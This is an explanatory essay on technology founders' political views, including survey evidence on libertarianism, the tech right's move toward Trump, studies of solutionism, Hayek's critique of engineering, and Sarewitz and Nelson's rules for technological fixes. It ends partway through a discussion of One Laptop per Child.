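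The researchers found technology founders and chief executives through Crunchbase, a database of technology companies and the people who run them. They contacted 4,245 people and received 691 replies, but excluded 88 from people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most respondents were millionaires, and a typical one had founded a company with about 100 employees. In the same week, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public. The founders who replied were much like those who did not, except that founders of failed companies were harder to reach. Crunchbase covers the whole country, so the survey was not limited to founders in Silicon Valley.

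### How many founders want a minimal state?

Broockman and colleagues asked people whether they would like a society where government "does nothing except provide national defense and police protection", which is close to Nozick's minimal state. They also asked people to choose among four positions, each combining either tight or light regulation of business with either taxing or not taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes.

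| Group | Agree with minimal state | Choose light regulation, tax the wealthy | Choose light regulation, don't tax the wealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 23.5% | 60.1% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 5.1% | 34.7% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 68.4% | 20.9% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 43.8% | 36.3% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 62.5% | 34.5% | 27.4% |

Broockman and Malhotra wrote in *America’s tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians* (Good Authority, 2017) that founders were less likely than Democratic voters to accept a description of libertarianism. The first column supports this, but the last column makes it doubtful. Anyone who really wants a government limited to the military and police should also reject both tight regulation and social programmes. Only 3.9 percent of Democrats in the public did so, although 43.8 percent had just agreed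 with the idea of a minimal state. People often agree with a survey statement without thinking through what it implies, and that probably happened here.

Founders and donors answered more consistently. About a fifth of founders rejected both regulation and redistribution, close to the share who wanted a minimal state. Founders are therefore probably more libertarian than Democrats, rich or not, and far less libertarian than Republican donors.

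Most founders did not hold libertarian views on tax and welfare. 83 percent supported higher taxes on people who make over $1 million a year, and 82 percent supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. Only 6 percent wanted the federal government to spend less on the poor. Libertarians would agree with the 96 percent who supported same-sex marriage and the 87 percent who thought free trade agreements were a good thing, but not with the 82 percent who favoured gun control.

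On regulation, founders held views similar to those of Republican donors. Among founders, 82 percent thought it was too hard to fire workers and wanted the government to make it easier. Some 74 percent wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 18 percent of Democratic donors, and 70 percent opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, named this combination "liberal-tarianism". Even a libertarian commentator, in the Cato Institute's *What would life be like if we overthrew politicians*, placed the founders with the centre-left of Tony Blair and Bill Clinton.

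### Values or self-interest?

Founders who accept higher income taxes but want to hire and fire as they please might only be looking after their companies. Broockman and colleagues tested this by asking about businesses in which founders had no stake. They asked half the founders and half the members of the public surveyed about Uber raising fares when demand is high, and asked the rest about florists raising prices on holidays. Among founders, 93 percent of those asked about Uber considered its pricing fair, and 96 percent of those asked about florists considered theirs fair. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public thought the florists were being unfair.

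In another experiment, the researchers varied the industry named in the statement that government regulation "does more harm than good". Founders agreed more when the statement named technology than when it named finance, by 0.78 points on a four-point scale. The difference was the same among Democratic donors and half as large among ordinary Democrats. Few of the donors had a technology company to protect, so self-interest may not fully explain the founders' answers.

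After a reviewer's comment, the researchers added a comparison that, unlike their main predictions, they had not registered in advance. They asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in six industries. Founders were more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas, and the gap was about the same for drones, self-driving cars and internet data. However, founders on average still leaned towards somewhat more regulation, even of technology. On a scale where 0 means more regulation and 0.5 means no change, they averaged roughly 0.28 for the first three industries and 0.35 for the technology ones. By contrast, they clearly disliked employment law and unions.

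The researchers also surveyed Stanford undergraduates, who had not yet made any money from technology. Among computer science majors, 57 percent wanted light regulation with redistribution, close to the figure for founders, compared with 39 percent of biology majors. The computer science students also agreed with founders about the florists. But they answered like other Democrats on unions, so founders may acquire their view of unions by employing people.

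These tests make it hard to argue that founders oppose only the rules that cost them money, but the tests do less to rule out a broader kind of self-interest. Almost any employer gains when unions are weak, and a student who hopes to start a company already has a reason to favor unregulated prices. Broockman and colleagues accept that students may be thinking of their future interests and that their data cannot establish causation.

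In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics*, Ferenstein replied to the charge that founders are "opportunistically liberal." He had interviewed dozens of them before the survey and thought their opinions came from a radical optimism about the future. In the survey, 80 percent of respondents put economic growth ahead of policies that would ensure equality but slow growth. Ferenstein makes a good case that these opinions fit together, but they could still be convenient for people who own fast-growing companies.

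### What has changed since 2017?

The survey weighted all founders equally, but a few very rich people have far more political influence than the rest. In July 2024 Elon Musk endorsed Donald Trump within an hour of an attempt on Trump's life. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run one of the largest venture capital firms, endorsed him the same month. That September, The New York Review of Books counted about a dozen other high-ranking Trump supporters in Silicon Valley and noted that almost all were venture capitalists, who invest other people's money in young companies.

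Kamala Harris had prominent supporters too. Fortune (2024) listed LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, former Meta executive Sheryl Sandberg, and Reed Hastings of Netflix, who reportedly gave $7 million. The Associated Press (2024) reported that more than 700 venture capitalists had joined a group called VCs for Kamala, and said investors had long been more politically divided than the region around them. According to The Star's *Exclusive-Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies* (2024), 98 percent of respondents to the group's own poll said that a few billionaires could not accurately reflect their views, though people who had joined a campaign for Harris were likely to say that.

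Political spending shifted toward Republicans much more than the number of endorsements would suggest. According to The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025), the 100 richest Americans spent over $1 billion on the 2024 federal elections, and more than 80 percent of it went to Republicans. Billionaires from technology and finance gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020, but about $509 million more to Republicans in 2024. Musk alone spent $294 million on federal and state elections, so if the $509 million includes him, as it seems to, he accounts for more than half of the Republican advantage. The Post combined technology with finance, so these totals don't show how much technology billionaires shifted on their own.

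Musk said in 2025 that he would pull back from political giving, but he was giving again by July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Democrats still have very rich donors. By July 2026, George Soros and his son Alex had put about $102.8 million into the 2026 elections, mostly through the family's Democracy PAC.

There is less evidence about the politics of founders who are not billionaires. Kovács and Sels (2025), in *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams*, matched startup founders to voter files from July 2023 and found 2,292 registered with one of the two main parties, 68 percent of them as Democrats and 32 percent as Republicans. In the 2017 survey, Democrats made up about 81 percent of founders who identified with either party, but the difference does not prove that founders moved right. Registering with a party is different from telling a researcher which one you prefer, and Kovács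 and Sels studied only companies with more than one founder. They also left out founders registered as independents or with the Libertarian Party, a group that would include some of the libertarians. Their data end a year before the 2024 endorsements.

Technology company employees barely shifted to the right. *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* (Pardes and Burke, 2022) reported that staff at Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta gave a slightly larger share of their donations to conservatives in 2022 than in the two previous election cycles. But in the 2024 cycle, about 80 percent of donations from the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats, and the ratio was similar at Google and Microsoft, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025). Almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters voted against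 Trump, Fortune (2025) reported. In 2026, employees of the AI company Anthropic gave unusually large sums directly to candidates, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, but their donations are no guide to the whole industry, because Anthropic is only one company and is publicly concerned about AI risk.

Bosses and staff in American business often differ politically. Research published by ProMarket found that most chief executives are still conservative, while senior managers, once evenly split, now lean strongly liberal. For a long time technology was unusual because its bosses were Democrats too.

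The evidence since 2017 suggests a large shift among a few very rich people and little change among employees. Most founders fall between these groups. Malhotra said in 2023 that he had no survey data on whether founders had changed, but he guessed that some had become more conservative about Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech.

### Why did some of them move right?

Commentators use the term "tech right" for the founders and investors who moved openly to the American right in the 2020s. Many of these founders and investors blame the Biden administration for their move, and venture capitalists had specific grievances. They earn most of their money when a company they have invested in goes public or sells to a larger one. Both became rarer after interest rates rose, and Biden's antitrust officials discouraged big companies from buying small ones. Venture funds raised 60 percent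 less in 2023 than in 2022, a record year.

Biden's securities regulator was pursuing cryptocurrency companies, in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested heavily. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm gave $44 million to Fairshake, a political fund that backs candidates based on their position on cryptocurrency. In October 2023 Biden also ordered developers of large AI models to share safety test results with the government. Andreessen said the country would be in "profound trouble" if AI faced the "reign of terror" he thought blockchain had faced.

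Biden also proposed a minimum tax of 25 percent on households worth over $100 million, which would have counted gains on unsold shares. The New York Review reported that Andreessen called this "the final straw". The 2017 survey by Broockman and colleagues had asked about taxes on people who make a certain amount each year, but much of a successful founder's fortune is in unsold shares, which an income tax does not reach. A founder could have supported higher taxes on millionaires in the survey and been angry about Biden's plan seven years later without changing his mind. The founders' support for redistribution therefore looks a little less generous.

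Regulation gave investors a reason to move right, but something else must have determined which of them did. The hundreds of venture capitalists who supported Harris faced the same tax plan and the same antitrust officials as those who moved right. Andreessen Horowitz was also divided. ABC News' *Which candidate is better for tech innovation?* reported that one of its general partners, John O'Farrell, backed Harris.

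One possible explanation for some technology leaders' turn against the Democrats is wounded pride. Biden did not invite Musk to a White House meeting of electric car makers in 2021, reportedly because Tesla had fought unions. Horowitz complained that Barack Obama, unlike Biden, "was always interested in what business had to say". Krugman's *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy* notes that in 2011 Americans were three times as likely to find technology companies more trustworthy than average as to find them less so, but that they no longer consider the industry especially trustworthy. *One of Silicon Valley's most prominent Democrats just said the party* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes Hoffman, still a Democratic donor, as conceding that his party "really did alienate a section of Silicon Valley". Critics on the left, including Unpopular Front in *Big Tech's Class War Politics*,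 reject this as the story of a spurned lover that lets rich men blame progressives for their own choices.

These critics usually attribute the shift to conflict between owners and employees. In Verso's *Class Struggle and the New Tech Right*, Justin Gilmore argues that greed alone cannot explain it, since Biden had assured rich donors that nothing would fundamentally change for them. Noah Smith described some of the conflict in Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*. Protests by Google employees led the company to give up defence contracts in 2018, and in 2024 it fired dozens of workers who had occupied offices over its contracts with Israel. A contributor to the LPE Project points out that Musk's mass layoffs at Twitter came before similar cuts at other companies and made their bosses look moderate.

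The 2017 survey gives this explanation some support, because founders already disagreed with other Democrats more sharply about unions and firing than about anything else. But they were voting for Hillary Clinton at the time, so their dislike of unions cannot by itself explain why some of them later left the party. Employers also did not need Trump to regain control. Smith says, for example, that a company can fire its diversity team without a Republican president in office.

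Stephen Bannon, a former Trump adviser, said of the technology leaders who dined at the White House in September 2025 that "they're all in for themselves", and predicted that they would change sides as soon as Trump's movement stumbled. Smith had made a milder version of the point in the summer of 2024, when Trump was the favourite and supporting him looked like good business. *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate power, estimates that large technology companies have spent at least $653 million to win favour with Trump and Republicans. But money spent to win favour is hard to tell apart from money spent out of conviction.

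Opportunism best describes the executives who warmed to Trump only after he had won. Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos sat near his family at the inauguration. Sam Altman, once a prominent Democratic donor, praised Trump's leadership on AI and by July 2025 was calling himself "politically homeless" (Lutz, 2025, *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself ‘politically homeless’*). Opportunism is a weaker description of Doug Leone of Sequoia Capital, who had donated to Republicans for years, or of Thiel, who backed Trump in 2016 but gave nothing to his 2024 campaign. Bannon's prediction can be properly tested only if Democrats regain the White House.

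### Is the tech right libertarian?

The best argument that principle drove the tech right's move to the Republicans is that its opinions changed less than the Democratic Party did. Founders already disliked regulation in 2017, but they could work within a party whose leaders mostly left them alone. Malhotra, using Hirschman's terms, describes them as a group that used its voice inside the party and might leave if that stopped working. He did not expect them to fit comfortably with Republicans either, and thought they would have to seek influence outside both parties. The largest donors moved to the Republicans anyway. A person who believes in light regulation can reasonably vote for whichever party offers more of it, and Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI order and to end what he called the persecution of cryptocurrency. Andreessen and Horowitz have since pursued the same aim by each giving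 $12.5 million to a fund that wants business-friendly AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

The rest of Trump's programme was much less libertarian. He campaigned on tariffs and mass deportation, while 87 percent of the founders in the 2017 survey had favoured free trade agreements and 56 percent had wanted more immigration. In August 2025 his administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, a purchase Nozick's minimal state could not make. Libertarians might still have judged Trump the lesser evil, but we would then expect them to complain about the tariffs and the government buying shares.

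Some members of the tech right want the state to do more, provided it works with their companies. Palantir, which Thiel and the Trump donor Joe Lonsdale co-founded, sells software to the immigration service for identifying people to deport. Lonsdale's firm, Thiel's firm and Andreessen Horowitz have invested in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and border surveillance towers. Andreessen and Horowitz have written that a second American century is possible if Washington spends its defence money on the right companies, and their firm spent almost $1 million on related lobbying in 2023.

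## Why would these beliefs favour engineering fixes over political ones?

People can favour technical fixes without wanting a small state. Anduril's surveillance towers, for example, are a technical answer to a political dispute about immigration, and the company's investors want the government to buy them. Critics still tend to treat a belief in technical fixes and a desire for a small state as linked, and there are four plausible reasons why they might be. People who distrust the state may rule out political remedies. People who admire the frontier may prefer building something new to reforming what exists. Engineers may see a conflict of interests as an inefficiency, and companies need solutions they can sell.

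### Giving up on politics

In *Beyond Folk Activism* (Cato Unbound, 2009), Patri Friedman, the co-founder of the Seasteading Institute, described most libertarian campaigning as "folk activism", an instinct left over from life in small tribes. Someone who disliked how the tribe shared its buffalo meat could change the custom by winning over a few dozen people, but a modern reformer has to win over tens of millions. Friedman doubted that libertarians ever would. He cited surveys in which at most 16 percent of people held libertarian beliefs, and he thought honest libertarians would always be short of campaign money because they had no favours to sell.

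He proposed changing people's incentives instead of their minds, and thought technology was the better tool for that. He compared the effects of birth control and the Zero Population Growth campaign on population growth and called the difference "monumental". Weinberg had praised the intrauterine device on similar grounds. Thiel wrote in his own Cato Unbound essay that in technology, unlike politics, "the choices of individuals may still be paramount".

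Birth control is an awkward example of a technical fix, because a political change was needed before everyone could use it. Some American states restricted it until the Supreme Court struck down their laws in 1965 and 1972.

The argument also gives libertarians a reason to avoid elections without showing that they should turn to engineering instead. Someone who rejects compulsory remedies can still choose charity, private insurance or persuasion, or decide that the problem is nobody else's business. Friedman himself admired the Free State Project, which requires no new technology. It asks 20,000 libertarians to move to New Hampshire and take part in politics there. By 2009 about 700 had moved and had elected four of the state's 400 representatives.

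Another libertarian, Brian Doherty, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Many Paths to Libertarianism* (2009) that Friedman was wrong to dismiss persuasion, since the web had made spreading ideas much easier and more fun. He saw technology as a way to do politics better. So distrust of the state rules out some remedies, but Friedman needed a separate claim about technology and incentives to choose among the rest.

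### Starting again somewhere else

Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, contrasted exit with "voice", by which he meant staying and trying to fix things by complaining, voting or organising. He thought the frontier had taught Americans to prefer exit. Many people in the eastern states had no real chance to go west, but the frontier myth still gave them a model for solving problems by leaving them behind. Leaving was neater than what he called the "messiness and heartbreak of voice". Hirschman put the hippies of his day in this tradition, and the communes that bought the *Whole Earth Catalog* fit it well.

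Friedman's practical reason for preferring a new settlement was that anyone who tries to reform an existing institution has to get past the people who benefit from it, while a new place has no such people yet. But it will have them as soon as somebody invests there, as Próspera's lawsuit against Honduras shows. The advantage is also hard to use when the people with the problem cannot or do not want to move.

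People on a frontier may also create new laws. The settlers Frederick Jackson Turner described founded new institutions, and Friedman wanted seasteads mainly as places to test constitutions. Google's co-founder Larry Page had a more modest idea, which sounds more like a pilot scheme than an escape from government. Wired quoted him as wanting "some safe places where we can try out some new things" and see how they affect society before anyone uses them in the normal world.

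Hirschman also noticed an opposite effect. When Americans cannot leave, he wrote, they use voice with unusual force, because they believe that people can perfect their institutions and solve their problems. He quotes a later essay in which Turner observed that the old frontier regions were turning to government and demanding primary elections, referendums and the power to recall officials. Turner considered these reforms substitutes for the free land that had run out. Frontier culture could therefore lead people either to found a new town or to campaign for a new law, and which lesson technology founders learned would depend on later history.

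### Engineers with something to sell

Engineers have reasons of their own to prefer technical fixes. Nachtwey and Seidl (2020), in *The Solutionist Ethic and the Spirit of Digital Capitalism*, trace solutionism partly to the culture of engineering and coding. They quote Mark Zuckerberg's "first principle" of engineering, which is to think of every problem as a system and assume that any system can be improved. This works very well for software. Removing a redundant step from a program usually harms nobody, but removing a city's limit on rents moves money from tenants to landlords. If two groups want incompatible things, there may be no inefficiency to remove. Sometimes a device does give both groups what they want, as Weinberg hoped desalination would, and engineers are the right people to look for one, but their training does not cover what to do if they fail to find it.

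Bill Gates says he looks at how innovation can help with any problem because it is "the one thing I know and the one thing I'm good at", and he calls it his hammer. People with other political views and in other professions also favour the tools they know; lawyers, for example, tend to suggest lawsuits.

An invention also has to make money, or few people will use it. As a boy, Page read a biography of Nikola Tesla, a brilliant inventor who could barely pay for his research, and decided it was better to be like Thomas Edison. Nachtwey and Seidl describe the ideal that grew from such lessons as a "philanthro-entrepreneur", who expects to do good and get rich by the same act. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis puts it more bluntly: "The world's biggest problems are the world's biggest business opportunities."

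Investors will fund a remedy only if somebody will pay for it, so a founder who concludes that a problem needs a new law has no company to pitch. Founders can be sincere and still, as a group, offer only products, because the people who favoured other remedies went to work elsewhere. The harm done by one product can also create a market for another. When critics accused technology companies of making their products addictive, the companies released tools to help people monitor their own use, which Nachtwey and Seidl call "second-order solutionism".

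### An app or a higher minimum wage?

Nachtwey and Seidl illustrate this outlook with low pay. They contrast a higher minimum wage or stronger unions with a budgeting app such as Even, which helps people manage what they already earn. Walmart began offering Even to its staff in 2017.

A budgeting app can help if a worker's money trouble comes from timing or planning. Suppose she earns $1,900 in an average month and spends $1,800, but her hours vary, so every few weeks she runs short and pays overdraft fees. Software that sets money aside in good weeks to cover bad ones would solve most of her problem. But if necessities such as rent and food cost her $2,100 a month, she has nothing to set aside, and the app can only show her the $200 shortfall.

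Supporters of a minimum wage usually assume that a low-paid worker's employer could pay her more but doesn't have to, because she has few other jobs to choose from. If they are right, the law raises her income, and the money comes out of profits or from customers through higher prices. If the employer has little to spare, it may cut her hours or hire fewer people, and she could end up worse off. A higher hourly rate also doesn't make her shifts more regular.

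Both diagnoses can be true of the same worker, and evidence about her pay, hours and spending would show which matters more. The remedies differ more sharply in who has to agree to them. The app needs its users' consent, while a legislature has to approve the minimum wage, which takes money from some people and gives it to others. A developer might therefore choose the app because she could release it next month, even if she had no theory of low pay.

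Crandall, Brown and McMahon argue in *Magicians of the Twenty-first Century* that Elon Musk and Thiel's talk of saving civilisation draws attention away from the labour their industry uses, including the immigrant women who assembled its electronics for low wages in the 1980s. They chose the two men for their fame and eccentricity, so their argument helps explain how such talk might affect an audience but is little evidence of how common it is.

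Most founders only partly fit the example. In the 2017 survey, they disliked unions but wanted to tax the rich to pay for social programmes, which is a political answer to low pay.

### What technology billionaires say

Nachtwey and Seidl also tried to measure how common solutionism is. To study how people in business justify what they do, they distinguished nine kinds of justification, including appeals to market competition, technical efficiency and the public good. They counted a paragraph as solutionist if it clearly approved of solving social problems through technology and enterprise.

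They applied this scheme to three collections of text. The first came from people on the 2015 Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans who had made their money in technology companies founded since the later 1990s, which excluded Gates and Steve Jobs. They count 30 such people, but their list has 28 names. They gathered 90 interviews, speeches and similar documents by these billionaires and divided them into paragraphs. The other two collections came from *Wired* and *Harvard Business Review*.

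| Source | Years | Paragraphs | How common is solutionism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology billionaires | 2009–2018 | 2,326 | The most common justification, closely followed by markets and efficiency |
| *Wired* | 1993–2019 | 1,514,839 | Less common than among the billionaires, but growing after the dot-com crash |
| *Harvard Business Review* | 1985–2020 | 161,204 | Marginal, with perhaps a slight recent rise |

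Coders classified 1,518 of the 1.7 million paragraphs by hand, and software estimated the proportion of each category in the rest. The software compares the wording of a whole collection with the wording typical of each category and finds the mixture of categories that fits best, without classifying individual paragraphs. Suppose a phrase appears in 30 percent of the hand-coded solutionist paragraphs and 5 percent of the others. If it appears in 10 percent of the whole collection, then about 20 percent of the collection is solutionist. The real calculation uses many word patterns at once and assumes that the language in the uncoded paragraphs is much the same as in the coded ones.

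The coders agreed on about 77 percent of paragraphs, and most of their disagreements were about whether a paragraph contained a clear justification. When Nachtwey and Seidl tested the software on paragraphs whose categories they already knew, its estimates were roughly right, but it found considerably too few paragraphs without a clear justification and spread the difference fairly evenly over the other categories. For this reason, they warn against reading much into small gaps. The billionaires' solutionism was only slightly more common than their enthusiasm for markets and efficiency, so it is safer to say that all three were common than to rank them.

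The version of the study published in *Theory, Culture & Society* in 2023 covered slightly more text. *Improving the world à la Silicon Valley* (Lorenz-Meyer, 2023) reports the same pattern for this version, with solutionism as the billionaires' most important justification and increasingly common in *Wired*, but only fleeting traces of it in *Harvard Business Review*.

Nachtwey and Seidl found that writers in *Wired* appealed most to markets and nonconformity in the 1990s, when the magazine was at its most libertarian. Solutionism gained ground later, after the dot-com crash and again after the financial crisis. If libertarian beliefs had been the main cause of solutionism, we might expect the two to have risen together. Nachtwey and Seidl suggest that technology companies began promising to solve social problems because the public had started to blame capitalism for neglecting them. *Wired*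 had also changed owners in 1998, so some of the shift may reflect different editors.

### Do they mean it?

The billionaires were speaking in public, often to promote a company. Nachtwey and Seidl also searched specifically for documents in which the billionaires explained their motives or set out a programme, and a billionaire asked about his motives will probably mention improving the world. In a collection of earnings calls, efficiency might have come first. The documents are also unevenly spread, with Musk, Page, Thiel, Brian Chesky of Airbnb and Jan Koum of WhatsApp accounting for 29 of the 90.

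Nachtwey and Seidl think most of these people believe what they say, but concede that most put profit first when it conflicted with their beliefs. They point out that Zuckerberg refused to sell Facebook to Yahoo in 2006 and explained his refusal by his belief that a company could be "a steward of humanity". But Facebook was soon worth many times what Yahoo had offered, so an owner who cared only about money would also have refused if he had expected this.

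Their better argument is that such talk has consequences whether or not the speaker means it. The Google employees whose protests ended a defence contract in 2018 had taken the company's old motto, "Don't be evil", seriously. Public statements can constrain a company even if they are poor evidence of what its founders think.

A larger problem with using the study to explain a preference for engineering over politics is that it did not measure one. Nachtwey and Seidl give, as a typical example of solutionism, a paragraph that praises driverless cars because a million people a year die in road accidents. Someone could say that and also want lower speed limits. To show a preference, the researchers would have had to find people rejecting the political remedy, or at least ignoring it when it was the obvious one.

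Nachtwey is also a firm critic of solutionism, which he described to SciTechDaily as "just an empty ideological shell". His criticism is a reason to keep the counts separate from his interpretation, but it does not invalidate the counts, which other researchers can check against the published coding rules.

### What software workers say

For *Building the Future?*, Thaa, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 software workers in Germany and Switzerland in 2020 and 2021. They found little of the strong solutionism that Nachtwey, one of the researchers, had found among billionaires. Most of the workers wanted their work to be useful to society or at least to the people around them. But some rejected the idea that they were changing the world, and one said that work was not the place to "combat world hunger".

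The workers interviewed imagined technology in three ways. Some saw it as a force that nobody controls. One said he could criticise the sun for rising in the morning, but it would make no difference. Others saw software as a tool, like a hammer or a plough, which people can use well or badly. One of them wanted the government to have a clear idea of how technology should change people's lives. A third group saw software as a separate world with its own rules. Only the tool view leads easily to politics, because people who think of technology as a force of nature don't believe that voting could change it.

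The workers' love of efficiency led them to criticise market competition. They complained that competing companies built incompatible systems and duplicated each other's products. One called the result "stupid", and another thought his own product was less meaningful because rival tools already did the job. Many preferred open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. An engineer's dislike of waste can therefore lead to criticism of capitalism as easily as of government.

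Few of them mentioned protests or belonged to a union, and those who were very unhappy at work seemed more likely to leave than to try to change the company. Hirschman called this kind of response "exit", but these people had shown no particular sign of libertarianism. Changing jobs may simply have been easy for them.

The seventeen Europeans Thaa and colleagues interviewed mostly make software for other businesses, so they cannot represent Silicon Valley's engineers. Thaa and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and noted that people at the big platforms might think differently. The interviews do show that a person can do this work without adopting the billionaires' outlook. This suggests that training alone does not produce that outlook, and owning the company may matter more.

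### Hayek's case against the engineer

Hayek, an economist whom libertarians admire, made one of the strongest attacks on the engineering view of society. In *Engineers and Planners*, he described an engineer's task as complete in itself, because the engineer has a single goal and a known supply of materials, and can plan every step before work starts. Hayek thought this completeness was partly an illusion, because the engineer relies on market prices without asking where they come from. When a rise in the price of steel upsets the plan, it looks irrational to an engineer who understands steel only as a material.

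Hayek saw prices as information. The price of a metal might rise because a mine had closed or because a factory abroad had found a better use for it, and an engineer could adjust without knowing which. He argued that this kind of knowledge, about particular places and moments, is always scattered among many people, so no central authority can collect it all. A merchant who knows where to find a spare machine cheaply contributes as much as the person who knows which machine is best. Hayek thought socialist planners were wrong to apply "engineering principles to the whole of society". In his Nobel lecture, he blamed some of the worst errors of economic policy on habits of thought carried over from other fields.

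A consistent follower of Hayek should therefore distrust anyone who claims to have found the computable solution to a social problem. Such claims are close to what Morozov defined as solutionism, so libertarians and left-wing critics have an unexpected opponent in common.

Libertarians who like technology can reasonably reply that Hayek objected to plans everyone must follow, whereas customers can ignore a budgeting app, rivals can improve on it, and few people suffer if it fails. On this view, an entrepreneur is partly like Hayek's merchant, who discovers what people want by trying to sell it to them. Friedman applied the same reasoning to government, because he thought nobody could know the best constitution in advance.

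The reply works for products that people can easily refuse. It works less well for a social network with billions of users, because the owner can change the rules for all of them at once and they have few other places to find their friends. It does not work at all for an app that a government makes compulsory. A libertarian who applied Hayek's argument consistently would therefore welcome many technical fixes but oppose some of Silicon Valley's most ambitious ones.

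### Technical fixes without libertarianism

Many people who wanted a powerful state have shared the engineer's ambitions. The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* (2026) describes the economist Thorstein Veblen, a critic of capitalism who believed in rule by engineers by the 1910s. He thought businessmen were too ignorant of industry to run it properly, and he strongly influenced the early technocrats, who wanted experts to govern. His complaint about business was similar to the one Thaa and colleagues heard from software workers a century later.

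Planned economies produced the most ambitious technical fixes. In the 1960s the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to help manage the economy, but the leadership never fully funded it. Chile's Cybersyn had a similar purpose. Weinberg, at his federal laboratory, and the Dutch ministers with their contact-tracing app also worked for the state. Lenz argues in *The digital spirit of green capitalism* that the European Union now pairs digital technology with environmental policy to revive two programmes that have lost public support.

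These officials and planners did not want to escape government. Weinberg's point that a device needs less agreement than a reform may appeal to politicians even more than to entrepreneurs, because politicians can lose elections over unpopular laws.

Of these beliefs, only distrust of the state gives a logical reason to favour technical fixes, and that reason is incomplete. A person who rejects compulsory remedies must find voluntary ones or do without, but voluntary remedies need not involve technology. The frontier idea's link to technical fixes is historical. Some Americans who had learned to solve problems by leaving came to see computers as the next place to go, though others with the same heritage campaigned for referendums. An engineer's habits and a company's need for customers also favour technical fixes, but they come with the trade and could push a socialist founder towards an app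 almost as strongly as a libertarian one.

Working in technology probably explains most of the preference for engineering fixes, since many people without libertarian beliefs have also wanted them, but the existing studies are not enough to confirm this. Broockman and colleagues asked founders about the minimal state but not whether they would rather solve a problem with a product or a law. Nachtwey and Seidl counted solutionist paragraphs without finding out which of the speakers wanted a minimal state. A survey that asked the same founders both questions, along with employers in other industries, would come much closer to an answer.

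## When does a technical fix for a social problem work?

A preference for technical fixes can do harm because the fixes often fail. Some have done more good than any reform of their time, but others have cost governments a great deal and changed almost nothing. In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, published *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* in *Nature* to help governments judge in advance whether a fix was likely to succeed.

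Nelson had wondered for decades why a country that could put a man on the moon could not do more for people in its ghettos. Yaqub (2015) takes up the same puzzle and contrasts the extremely fast change in transport and telecommunications with the much slower progress on education and crime.

### Vaccines and reading lessons

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Nearly everyone wants both, and researchers have studied both at length, but only vaccination has improved dramatically. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives the three rules they drew from this comparison.

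Sarewitz and Nelson argued, first, that the technology itself must produce most of the effect that solves the problem. Almost everything that matters in vaccination happens inside the patient's body after the injection, so vaccines succeed even in what they called "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". By contrast, how well a method of teaching reading works depends on the teacher, the size of the class and whether the child has any books at home.

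People must also be able to judge the results by criteria that few of them dispute. A child either catches measles or does not, which helps parents, schools, insurers and manufacturers cooperate even though they want different things. No method of teaching reading has won such acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that the methods had become more effective over a century. In *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, Pielke describes eyeglasses as an uncontroversial fix and nuclear power as a bitterly contested one. Anybody can tell whether glasses work by putting them on, but people who agree on how much electricity a reactor produces may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

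Sarewitz and Nelson's remaining rule is that research is most likely to solve a social problem when it improves a standard technique that already works. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of 1796 came from trial and error and a country belief that milkmaids who caught cowpox were safe from smallpox. It worked long before anyone understood immunity, and it gave later scientists something to improve. Without such a technique, researchers have to find out how the problem works, which may take decades and may fail. Sarewitz and Nelson did not object to such research, but they did not want anyone to advertise it as a solution.

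The rule about measurement is a little too optimistic, because people can know how to measure a benefit and still refuse it. In *The Vaccine Exception*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in early 2021, Sarewitz noted that politicians who had played down Covid were queuing for the vaccine, and wrote that the vaccine "even trumps politics". By the end of that year, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to be vaccinated. His warning in the same essay that vaccines are "an exception, not an exemplar" has held up better. He contrasted them with masks, whose effect depends on the material, the fit, the room and the distance between people, and about which scientists were nearly as uncertain as they had been a century earlier.

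### A laptop for every child

In 2005, Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched One Laptop per Child, a project to give children in poor countries cheap, sturdy computers. It operated in more than 40 countries, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*. In Peru, researchers compared rural primary schools chosen at random to receive the laptops with similar schools that did not get them. After 15 months, they found no effect on achievement or enrolment.

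Fifteen months may be too short for a child to benefit from a computer. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) therefore used ten years of official records from 531 schools for *Laptops in the Long Run*. They found no significant effect on the schools' academic performance, and some evidence that children in the laptop schools progressed through the grades more slowly. The children became better at using computers, but they were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to go to university.

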